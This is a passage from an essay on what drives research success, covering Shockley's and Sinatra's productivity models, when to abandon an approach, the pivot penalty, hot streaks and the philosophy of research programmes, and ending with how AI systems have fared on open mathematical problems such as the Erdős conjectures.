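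*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, recounts his explanation. To publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, decide to submit the paper, and persist with the changes the journal wants. If her chances of clearing these eight hurdles are *p*₁ to *p*₈, the rate at which she publishes is proportional to

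*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Suppose a project has to clear eight hurdles, and one researcher has a 60% chance at each while another has a 90% chance. The second is only one and a half times as likely to clear each one, but she finishes 43% of her projects (0.9⁸) while the first finishes 1.7% (0.6⁸). If they start the same number of projects, she publishes about 26 times as much.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Output itself then follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very productive people, none of whom has to be extraordinary at any one step.

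The model also shows why there may be no single answer to which factor matters most. A third researcher, with a 90% chance of clearing each of seven hurdles but only a 10% chance of recognising a worthwhile result, would finish 4.8% of her projects. Raising that 10% to 20% would double her output, while perfecting any other step would add only 11%. For a colleague who gives up whenever a journal asks for changes, persistence would matter most. If everyone in a department were equally persistent, persistence would explain none of the differences in their output, even though nobody could publish without it.

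Circumstance can also make up for a missing skill. If the third researcher found a co-author with a 90% chance of spotting good results, she would finish 43% of her projects too.

Readers of the post objected that cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier, would produce the same lopsided distribution. Shockley noticed that the best researchers earned perhaps twice the average salary but produced ten times as much, and concluded that laboratories should pay whatever it takes to hire them. But if much of that output comes from accumulated resources, a laboratory that hires the person without the resources may not get the same output.

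### When the best paper comes

Shockley was explaining how much people publish, but for hard problems it is more useful to know who produces the rare important paper, and when. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received from the *Physical Review* journals within ten years.

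Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues found no evidence that this was due to a creative peak. They randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, leaving the publication dates unchanged. If physicists did their best work during a creative peak, shuffling would have changed when their most-cited papers tended to appear, but the shuffled careers were indistinguishable from the real ones.

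The random-impact rule is that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they write. It tends to come early because people write more papers in those years. Someone who writes 30 of her 40 papers before the age of 50 has a 75% chance of writing her most-cited one by then, even if her ability never declines. The physicist Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won it for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

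Papers didn't get steadily better just before the best one either, and those after it were no better than those before. The rule is encouraging for people who persist, because their next paper is as likely to be their best as any earlier one. But it covers only the order of papers within a career, and people could still differ greatly in how good their papers tend to be.

### From equal scientists to Q

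Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model draws every paper's impact from the same distribution, so a prolific scientist's best paper tends to have more impact only because she has more tries.

The impact of a scientist's best paper doesn't rise with the number of papers at the rate this model predicts. The model also predicts that, with enough papers, every scientist's average impact would settle near the same value, but some physicists' averages stay well above it, and these physicists write the most-cited papers.

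So Sinatra and colleagues gave each scientist a constant, Q:

impact of a paper = Q × *p*

Here *p* is the potential of the project, which the model draws at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. If three scientists with Qs of 10, 3.3 and 1.5 each work on a project with a potential of 10, their papers will get 100, 33 and 15 citations. These Qs are close to those of three physicists in the data, each with about 100 papers.

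A high Q helps far more than extra output does. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 would have to write at least 100 papers to expect one to reach 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 could expect the best one to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers would add about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

### One paper, three papers, a career

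Taking logarithms again turns the product into a sum, so the variation due to Q and the variation due to *p* can be added. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log *p*. Q therefore accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variance in the log impact of a single paper.

Over several papers, good and bad luck partly cancel out, while Q stays the same. For the average of *n* papers, Q's share is

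0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*)

The last column of the table gives the chance that a scientist whose log Q is one standard deviation above average does better than an average scientist.

| Papers averaged | Q's share of the variance | Chance that the higher-Q scientist does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 3 | 40% | 72% |
| 10 | 69% | 86% |
| 28 | 86% | 96% |

The estimates imply that a typical physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers. Over that many papers, chance hardly affects a scientist's average impact, though it has a large effect on any one paper. The same data can therefore support both people who credit ability for whole careers and people who credit luck for single discoveries.

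Someone who works on hard open problems may make only two or three serious attempts in a lifetime, so her results should depend more on luck than a prolific author's average does. This is an inference, since most of the physicists' papers were not attempts on famous problems, and both variances could differ for such attempts. Ten years on one conjecture may also include dozens of separate ideas, which would make the result depend more on ability.

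Even if ability explains only a small share of the variance, it can greatly change the odds of a breakthrough. Suppose a scientist with an average Q has a 1% chance that any given paper will reach a very high level of impact. On the same estimates, the chance is about 3% for someone one standard deviation higher and 8% for someone two standard deviations higher. Over three papers, their chances of at least one breakthrough are roughly 3%, 9% and 23%. The third scientist is almost eight times as likely to succeed as the first, but all three will probably fail, just as most Olympiad gold medallists never won a Fields Medal.

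### What Q may contain

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge. But they calculate it from citations, so anything that consistently raises a scientist's citations will raise her Q. They admit that they don't know how much Q depends on education, institution or the size of the field, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected these factors.

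Leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's Q, but this check doesn't exclude the effect of spending thirty years in a department full of good collaborators. Prestigious workplaces do seem to raise output. The Olympiad study suggests that surroundings could be a large part of Q. Its figures imply that contestants from low-income countries received about a third fewer citations per paper than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, so they would have a lower Q in the model.

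Reputation may also affect citations, since researchers may cite a paper because they know its author or have seen others cite it. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. Papers that already have citations then attract more, whatever their quality. This simple model can't produce scientists whose papers are consistently well cited, but the article argues that an extended version can, even if all scientists are equally talented. Consistently high citations therefore don't prove that scientists differ in talent, though the model doesn't prove that copying is the cause either. Copying also doesn't easily explain why people's Olympiad scores at school predict their citations decades later.

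The model is also weak on strategy, because it assumes that everyone draws projects from the same distribution and so no one is better at choosing them. Sinatra and colleagues report that project potential is uncorrelated with Q, and conclude that scientists pick projects at random. But nobody can observe a project's potential directly. If one scientist doubles her citations by choosing better problems and another doubles hers by solving ordinary problems better, their records look the same and both get a higher Q. Skill in choosing problems may therefore be a large part of Q.

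The random-impact rule counts against the idea that scientists' taste in problems improves steadily over their careers. If it did, their best work should tend to come late in their sequence of papers, and it doesn't. Perhaps taste improves but other things get worse, such as the time a senior scientist has for research.

Citations are also an imperfect substitute for solutions, and they leave out failed attempts, which are most of the evidence on a hard open problem. The sample includes only people who kept publishing for 20 years. If those with the lowest Qs had already left, Q would vary less in the sample than among everyone who started, and 18% would underestimate Q's share.

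### Later tests

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra later applied the model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books in *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019). The random-impact rule again fitted all of them well, but the proportions were quite different: in every field, luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in the impact of a single work. Among the sciences, its share ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy.

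That leaves 44–48% for Q, compared with 18% in the physics study. On these figures, Q would account for over 70% of the variance in the average of three papers, rather than 40%. The difference may come partly from how broad the fields were. A biologist in a heavily cited speciality gets more citations for everything she writes, which would raise her estimated Q in the model. Janosov and colleagues also warn that what they call luck may include more than chance. So the 18% estimate comes from one group of physicists, and the share could easily be more than twice as large.

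The random-impact rule also has exceptions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they won tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. The academics' most-cited papers tended to come before tenure. In comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system, the most-cited paper came at a random point, as the rule predicts.

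Tripodi and colleagues think the pressure to win tenure brings out people's best work. They also found that academics took on more novel and riskier work after getting tenure, which could lower their citations without any loss of ability. Selection may also contribute, because the sample contains only people who got tenure, and a highly cited paper before the decision presumably helped them get it. Some of them would have been promoted because of a lucky paper they couldn't repeat.

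A scientist's level is also not perfectly constant, since *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' high-impact papers can come in clusters. Sinatra and colleagues had tested stability by comparing Q in the first and second halves of 823 careers. For 95% of the scientists, the difference was no larger than shuffling their papers could produce. But a career needed only 50 papers to be included, and with 25 in each half, luck alone could easily make the two estimates differ by 30%, which would hide modest changes.

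Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate a lasting personal advantage from momentum, in which one success helps the next for a while. They studied programmers who publish packages (software that other programs can build on) and measured each package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and repeated the analysis on a second half of the sample. Programmers' biggest successes came at almost random points in their careers, though slightly earlier than chance would predict.

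To detect momentum, Ibrahim and Zaki looked at how similar the impact of two works by the same person was, depending on how many works lay between them:

*r*(*k*) = *A* + *Bρ*ᵏ

Here *r*(*k*) is the correlation between works *k* places apart. The second term represents momentum, and it shrinks towards zero as *k* grows because *ρ* is less than 1. A lasting advantage keeps even distant works similar, so it appears in *A*.

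In the main analysis, a stable factor explained about a quarter of the variation in impact (*A* ≈ 0.25). But it accounted for only about a fifth of the tendency of one success to predict another (*A*/(*A* + *B*)), and momentum accounted for the rest. The stable factor's share is very uncertain. When Ibrahim and Zaki excluded a period for which they had no direct data, it rose to about a third in one half of the sample and to 100% in the other.

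If momentum matters in science too, a model with a constant Q will include some of its effect in its estimate of the person's Q. Ibrahim and Zaki avoid calling even the stable part ability, because studies of the platform these programmers use have found that reviewers' judgements depend on a contributor's apparent gender and country. They also found no change in the stable factor's share of the variation after ChatGPT's release, which might have narrowed or widened the gaps between programmers. But they could rule out only changes of more than about 23 percentage points.

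### Forecasting a career

If Q is fairly stable, a scientist's early papers should help predict how often her later ones are cited. Sinatra and colleagues used each physicist's first 20 papers to forecast her h-index at 40 papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each. For 71% of the physicists, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast. That is better than guessing, but the figure should have been about 95% if the model described careers fully.

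Forecasts of a researcher's future h-index make careers look more predictable than they are, because an h-index can't fall. Someone who has reached 20 will still have at least 20 in five years, even if she never publishes again. A fairer test is to predict the increase. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study that did this for forecasts based on the h-index and found that their accuracy dropped sharply. For researchers early in their careers, whom hiring committees most need to judge, the forecasts were almost useless.

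How much scientists publish is easier to predict. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024) found that scientists with very weak publication records hardly ever became highly productive later. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024), a study of 320,000 late-career scientists, also found that early publishing success was strongly correlated with later success. It suggests that some scientists may be exceptional from the start, or that an early lucky break may bring some of them grants and further success. Both studies measured the number of papers, which isn't a good guide to breakthroughs. When Sinatra and colleagues tested how well several measures picked out Nobel laureates, Q did best, even when calculated only from early papers, and the number of papers did worst.

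The Q model also gives an estimate of how much one success reveals about a person. Suppose a paper chosen at random from an unfamiliar physicist's work has nine times the typical number of citations. On the original estimates, the best guess is that her next paper will get about one and a half times the typical number, because most of the first paper's success was probably luck. A record of 28 papers averaging 1.6 times the typical number would support the same forecast with much more confidence. A famous solution is even weaker evidence than the randomly chosen paper, because people usually hear of a researcher through her best work.

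## When to stay with an approach and when to leave it

One failed year is weak evidence against an approach, and several failed years are stronger evidence. If a mathematician has spent four years on one method without success, people who credit persistence would tell her to carry on, because most people give up too early, while people who credit strategy would take the four years as a reason to look for another method.

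A simple calculation shows when she should leave. Suppose her approach has a 50% chance of being sound, meaning that it can solve the problem at all. If it is sound, it has a 20% chance of succeeding each year. If it is unsound, it will never succeed, but she can't see this directly. After *t* failed years, the chance that the approach is sound is

0.5 × 0.8ᵗ / (0.5 × 0.8ᵗ + 0.5)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the approach is sound but has failed *t* times anyway. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the approach was never going to work. Multiplying the result by 20% gives her chance of success in the coming year.

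| Failed years | Chance that the approach is sound | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 21% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 14% | 2.9% |

Now suppose she has thought of a new approach that is 30% likely to be sound and would work equally fast, which gives it a 6% chance of success in its first year. She should therefore stay with the old approach for four years and then leave, even though it was much more promising than the new one when she began. The four years should affect her decision only as evidence about the old approach, not because she would hate to waste them.

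When she should switch depends heavily on how promising the alternative is. If the fresh approach were 45% likely to be sound, she should switch after one failed year. If it were only 15% likely, she should wait until she has had eight. So "don't give up" can be good advice for someone with no other ideas but bad advice for a colleague with the same record who has a promising alternative.

Leaving needn't be final either. After one failed year on the new approach, it is about 26% likely to be sound and has a 5.1% chance of succeeding in the next year, compared with 5.8% for the approach she left. If she has no third idea, she should go back to the first, as Wiles returned to a method he had dropped.

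### Partial progress and the cost of switching

Researchers usually learn more in a year than whether they have solved the problem. Suppose the mathematician proves an intermediate result in her fourth year, and a sound approach would be twice as likely as an unsound one to produce it. The chance that her approach is sound then rises from 29% to 45%. If she makes no further progress, she should leave after seven failed years instead of four.

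A lack of progress can be a reason to leave an approach earlier than planned. If 80% of sound approaches and 40% of unsound ones would produce a useful intermediate result within two years, and her approach has produced none in that time, it is only about 18% likely to be sound, and she should leave it at once.

The difficulty is judging how strongly a partial result suggests that the approach can solve the problem. An approach that can't solve it may still keep producing lemmas. If it would produce them as readily as an approach that can, the lemmas are no reason to stay. They may still make good papers, so researchers can be tempted to count them as progress on the problem.

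Switching also takes time. Suppose she has ten years and would need one of them to learn the fresh approach. If she leaves after four failed years and stays with the fresh approach, she has a 43.7% chance of solving the problem by the end. If she leaves after six, the chance is 46.1%, and if she never leaves, it is 44.6%. The year spent learning moves the best time to leave from four years to six, and makes leaving after four slightly worse than never leaving. But the three figures are close, so in this example a mistake of a year or two matters less than the quality of the approaches she can think of.

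### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

These calculations assume that she knows how quickly a sound approach would work. For an open problem she usually doesn't, and a failure could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies this case. In its model, a solver can at any time think up a new approach at a fixed cost, and that approach is either valid or flawed. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches work faster on easy problems.

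If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach the same amount of effort and then leave it for good. That amount is larger when new approaches take more effort to find, and smaller when valid approaches should work quickly. If the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is, it is worth returning to abandoned approaches.

Suppose a sound approach has a 20% chance of success per year if the problem is easy and 5% if it is hard, that easy and hard are equally likely, and that half of all approaches are sound. After four years without success, the mathematician's first approach is 38.0% likely to be sound. She then spends four years on a second approach, which also fails. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first failure is weaker evidence against the first approach, and the chance that the first approach is sound rises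 to 38.9%.

That is a tiny rise, and progress is also slower on a hard problem, so the first approach's chance of succeeding in the next year falls from 3.8% to 3.6%. But the chance for a completely new approach falls further, from 5.8% to 5.3%. This makes returning to the first approach relatively more attractive, and it is the better choice if finding a new approach takes enough effort. In one of Wu's examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then divides her effort between the two for another 0.13 units before looking for a third.

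In Wu's model, the solver never stops looking for new approaches if hard problems are still solvable. This gives only limited support for persistence, because the model treats the solver's working time as free and gives her nothing else to work on. It can show how to divide effort among approaches to one problem, but not when to drop that problem for another. In the model, an entrepreneur who has to share the proceeds with an investor tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. Something similar could happen to a researcher who must do all the work of learning a new method but would get only part of the credit for its success.

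### Testing what could sink the project

The mathematician in these examples learns slowly because she can only wait to see whether she succeeds. Steinhardt (2018) argues in *Research as a stochastic decision process* that researchers can often learn much faster by choosing which parts of a project to do first. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to start with the easy parts, then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away most of the work.

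His rule is to start with whatever is most informative per unit of time. Suppose a researcher's proof needs two parts. Part A is a long, familiar calculation that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success. Part B is unfamiliar, takes two hours and has a 65% chance of success. Her overall chance of success is the same in either order, but if she starts with A, she will spend an average of 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours before she either finishes or finds that the proof fails, compared with 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours if she starts with B.

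With more than two parts, Steinhardt suggests ranking them by how fast failures would appear. If a part takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, its failure rate is

−ln(*p*) / *T*

The rate is about 0.009 an hour for A and 0.215 for B, so B comes first. The formula assumes that a failure can show up at any point. If it shows up only at the end, the order can change. For a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance, the formula puts the long task slightly ahead, but the calculation of average time favours the short one, so the hardest part doesn't always come first.

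This resembles Fischbach's advice to run decisive experiments early, but Steinhardt goes further. He recommends looking for evidence that is quick to get about every part of a project before completing any of them, for example by checking a few thousand data points before building a whole dataset, or by searching for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Miranda (2026) similarly recommends finding the one assumption whose failure would ruin the project and testing it first.

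Steinhardt also recommends trying to prove that an approach can't work. Suppose the mathematician's approach is 50% likely to be sound, and a few months of looking for a fatal flaw would expose an unsound approach 60% of the time. Finding a flaw would save her years. If she doesn't find one, the approach is now 71% likely to be sound, and she has a better reason to persist. Steinhardt similarly says that when he feels pessimistic about an idea but can't rule it out, he often becomes more optimistic.

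He is strict about when an idea can be ruled out. A failed experiment may have tested only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea, so it is hardly evidence against the others. Finding out why it failed can rule out many of the others at once. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, although he'd had the data to see this within the first couple of weeks.

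Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted this method, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He admits that other changes contributed. One researcher's before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence, because people often change their habits when things are going unusually badly and would have improved anyway. His rule works only for projects that divide into parts, and in some open problems the part most likely to fail is the whole problem, which can't be reduced to a version that takes two hours.

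### How students and mathematicians spend twenty minutes

Alan Schoenfeld, an American mathematician who turned to studying how people learn mathematics, recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), he collected hundreds of hours of tape. He divided each session into episodes. Scott (1994), who applied the method to other experts and novices, lists these as reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying. The episodes show how long people stay with an approach and whether they stop to ask if it is working.

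Schoenfeld reports in *Learning to think mathematically* that in about 60% of attempts, the students he studied read the problem, quickly chose a direction and followed it "come hell or high water". One pair spent their full twenty minutes on a calculation. When he asked how the answer would have helped them with the original problem, they couldn't say.

A mathematician whom Schoenfeld recorded working on a geometry problem spent more than half his time trying to understand it before committing to a plan. He had plenty of bad ideas, but he kept checking whether each one was helping and dropped those that weren't. He solved the problem, which most students failed to do, although he had not worked on geometry for years.

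Schoenfeld thinks students can learn to monitor their own work. In his problem-solving course, he walked around the room asking students what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts stuck to one direction whether or not it was working, and the students solved more problems. But they had also practiced for a term with a gifted teacher, so better monitoring may explain only part of the improvement.

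Mathematicians with doctorates don't always monitor their progress well. According to Selden and Selden, many of the eight PhD mathematicians in DeFranco's (1996) pilot study neither solved the problems nor kept track of their progress as Schoenfeld's experts had. DeFranco then compared eight mathematicians who had national or international reputations with eight who had doctorates but no such reputation, and the eminent group did much better. This is consistent with monitoring helping mathematicians succeed. But DeFranco chose the groups by their success, and greater ability may both make people more successful and make it easier for them to see that an approach is failing.

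Schoenfeld's students spent twenty minutes, rather than seven years, on problems with known solutions, and anyone who checked could usually tell within minutes that a direction was wrong. The habit of stopping to check probably carries over to research, since a researcher who never asks how her current work would help solve the problem can waste years as easily as the students wasted their twenty minutes.

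### The cost of moving to another field

Some researchers change their subject as well as their approach, and the largest study of such moves suggests that they carry a penalty. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the journals that each new paper cites with those its authors had cited before. Their scale runs from 0, for a paper that draws on the same mix of journals, to 1, for one that draws on entirely different journals. According to Nature Asia (2025), the main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015.

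Papers had less impact the further they moved from their authors' earlier work, a loss called the pivot penalty. Of the papers that stayed closest, 7.4% were hits (among the 5% most cited), compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest. Papers that moved further were also harder to publish. Patents showed a similar decline in impact, and the penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity.

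People might move because their old work is going badly, in which case they would have done poorly wherever they worked. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a partial test, because it gave researchers in many fields a sudden outside reason to change direction. COVID papers received a lot of attention, but their impact fell steeply the further the researchers had moved from their earlier work. This makes it harder to attribute the penalty to unpopular topics or to people running out of ideas. Selection could still explain part of it, since many of those who moved furthest may have written one quick paper and then returned to their old field.

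A referee also thought, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), that the study had explored the benefits of pivoting too little, that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the result, and that fields might be a better measure of distance than journals. Timing matters for open problems because a researcher who enters a new field may write two weak papers while learning it and an excellent one five years later. By then her recent papers are in the new field, so the excellent one no longer counts as a large move. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature*, which published the study, responded in an editorial that science should encourage people to explore new fields.

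Hill and colleagues measured moves between areas of research, which are often much larger than a change of approach. Wiles, for example, changed methods within number theory, and the journals he cited probably changed little. The pivot penalty is therefore a reason to be careful about leaving a field, but a much weaker reason to stay with a failing method. It does help explain why researchers stay, because the best alternative may lie in a field where they would start at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage counts against switching in the stopping calculation.

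### Exploring and then focusing

Research on hot streaks seems more encouraging for people who change approaches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and found that their best papers cluster in time. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. About 90% had at least one hot streak, a period when their papers had clearly more impact than usual. Most of those scientists had only one, which typically lasted about 3.7 years.

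Hot streaks are consistent with the random-impact rule. A streak can start anywhere in the sequence of a scientist's papers, so the best paper still appears at a random point. But impact varies over a career, whereas the Q model assumes it is constant. The scientists didn't publish more papers than usual during hot streaks, so extra output can't explain them.

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked at what people were doing when their streaks began. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics according to shared references, and measured how widely the papers were spread with

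*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *n*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of papers on topic *i*, and *n* is the number of papers. For someone with eight recent papers, *H* is 0 if all are on one topic, 1/3 if four are on each of two topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic.

Scientists tended to spread their work more widely than usual before a hot streak and to concentrate it once the streak began. For example, the spread of John Fenn's work, measured as *H*, fell from 0.55 before his streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the work that won him the Nobel Prize. Scientists were 19.2% more likely than the baseline to start a hot streak when they explored and then focused. They were less likely than the baseline to start one when they explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern.

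A 19.2% increase is modest. It would raise a 10% chance of a streak starting at a given point to about 12%. The shift from exploration to focus may also be a result of a discovery rather than its cause, since someone who finds something exciting while exploring will naturally concentrate on it, and someone who finds nothing will keep looking. Liu and colleagues report that the topic people chose to focus on was less likely to be the newest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had explored. This counts somewhat against that explanation, because it suggests people weren't simply following their latest success.

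Hot streaks and the pivot penalty are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Exploratory papers may do badly, as the pivot penalty predicts. The papers in a hot streak build on a topic the scientist has already explored, so they needn't involve large moves. The topics she explores before the streak may also be close together, since she can explore several without leaving her field.

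Whether exploration produces more hits overall depends on how much it improves a scientist's other work. Suppose she writes 16 papers. If they all stay close to her earlier work, with a hit rate of 7.4%, she can expect about 1.2 hits. If she spends six papers on the largest kind of move, at 2.2%, her other ten need a hit rate of about 10.5% to give the same total. With smaller moves, the other ten would need less improvement. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of research laboratories, estimated through simulations that the laboratories would have produced substantially less and received fewer citations if they had never explored.

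### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

Philosophers of science have argued about the same decision for whole research programmes. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether a programme is in trouble. A programme, in his sense, has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Every programme has failures, so Lakatos judged programmes by these adjustments. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

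The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed that the pull of an unknown planet explained why a known one did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. In 1846 he proposed one to explain the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he told them to look. In 1859 he proposed another, later named Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

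By Lakatos's standard, the proposal about Uranus was progressive and the one about Mercury failed. In the stopping calculation, the discovery of Neptune counts as very strong partial progress, because a false theory was unlikely to predict an unknown planet's position correctly. But in 1860 nobody could have told from the form of the Vulcan proposal that it would fail, and it was reasonable to look for the planet.

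Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher, argued that the test has practical force only with a time limit, because supporters of a degenerating programme can otherwise always reply that it will recover. But any limit is arbitrary. If it is reasonable to wait ten years, it is hard to see why it isn't reasonable to wait eleven. Some programmes do recover after a very long time. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the Sun, and Copernicus revived the idea some 1,800 years later.

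Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as she admits how badly it is doing, but he thought journals could reject her papers and funders could deny her money. Feyerabend replied that a standard which permits a scientist to stay or leave gives her no guidance, and he called Lakatos a fellow anarchist.

Feyerabend is right that the number of years alone can't settle whether to leave a programme. The stopping calculation avoids an arbitrary limit by comparing the programme with the best alternative, as Lakatos also did. But it requires an estimate of how likely each one is to be sound, and supporters and critics usually disagree about that, as AI safety researchers do about sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting AI models. Famous recoveries, such as that of Aristarchus's theory, don't help much with the estimate because of survivorship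 bias, since few people can name the ancient theories that never recovered.

### Why a field may need stubborn people

A field can benefit when some researchers stay with an approach that is no longer the most promising, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. If every scientist wants to solve the problem and has the same evidence, they will all choose the most promising approach. The field would often do better if some of them chose another.

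The numbers from the stopping calculation show why. Suppose ten researchers have one year, and each has a separate 20% chance of success if her approach is sound. If all ten choose the fresh approach, which is 30% likely to be sound, the chance that anyone solves the problem is

0.30 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 27%

If five of the ten researchers stay with the old approach, which is 29% likely to be sound, and the other five try a second one, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 36%. A tenth researcher on the same approach adds little if it is sound, because the other nine would probably solve the problem without her, and nothing if it is unsound. Having five people on a second approach gives the field a chance of success even if the old one is unsound.

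Ambition can produce much the same split. Kitcher pointed out that scientists who want fame may divide their work better than those who care only about the truth, and Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever is first contributes to this. If all ten researchers take the fresh approach, each has less than a 3% chance of being first. If one of them returns to the old approach alone, her chance is about 5%, even after allowing for rivals who get there sooner. Her odds of solving the problem are slightly worse, but her odds of getting the credit are much better. This works only if she knows what the others are doing and doesn't need their help.

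The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models, published in 2007 and 2010, to show that communication can make a field give up on a method too early. In the models, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better, and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the group agrees quickly but settles on the worse method more often. A few unlucky results can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds.

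Zollman's example is the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. His method was poorly suited to detecting the bacterium responsible, but most researchers abandoned the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium around 1980 and won the Nobel Prize in 2005. If a few laboratories had ignored Palmer's result and kept looking, doctors might have had the right treatment decades sooner.

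Too much stubbornness hurts a group in the models as well. Zollman found that either limited communication or strong initial opinions could help a group, but that with both, its members kept disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that limiting communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the group is small, the data are scarce and the two methods are hard to tell apart. Many hard open problems probably meet those conditions, since few people work on them and attempts produce little data.

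The researchers who stay with an approach still bear most of the risk. In the example with ten researchers, there is about a one in five chance that at least one of the five on the old approach will succeed that year, and if the approach is unsound, they may have nothing to publish. A funder who wants someone to keep working on an unfashionable approach may therefore have to pay for several years of work that will probably fail.

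## What AI systems show when they attempt open problems

Researchers can run the same AI system on the same problem many times to see how often it succeeds, whereas they can't rerun Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem from 1986. They can also give the system more time or money while its ability stays fixed, count every failure, and compare several systems on the same budget.

Most reports of AI systems solving open problems leave out the failures. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026)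 noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains more generally that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of computing or the human help involved.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test designed to avoid this. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online catalogue of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open, Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. Any solution had to be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had found it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how five AI systems did on the resulting 68 conjectures.

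Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

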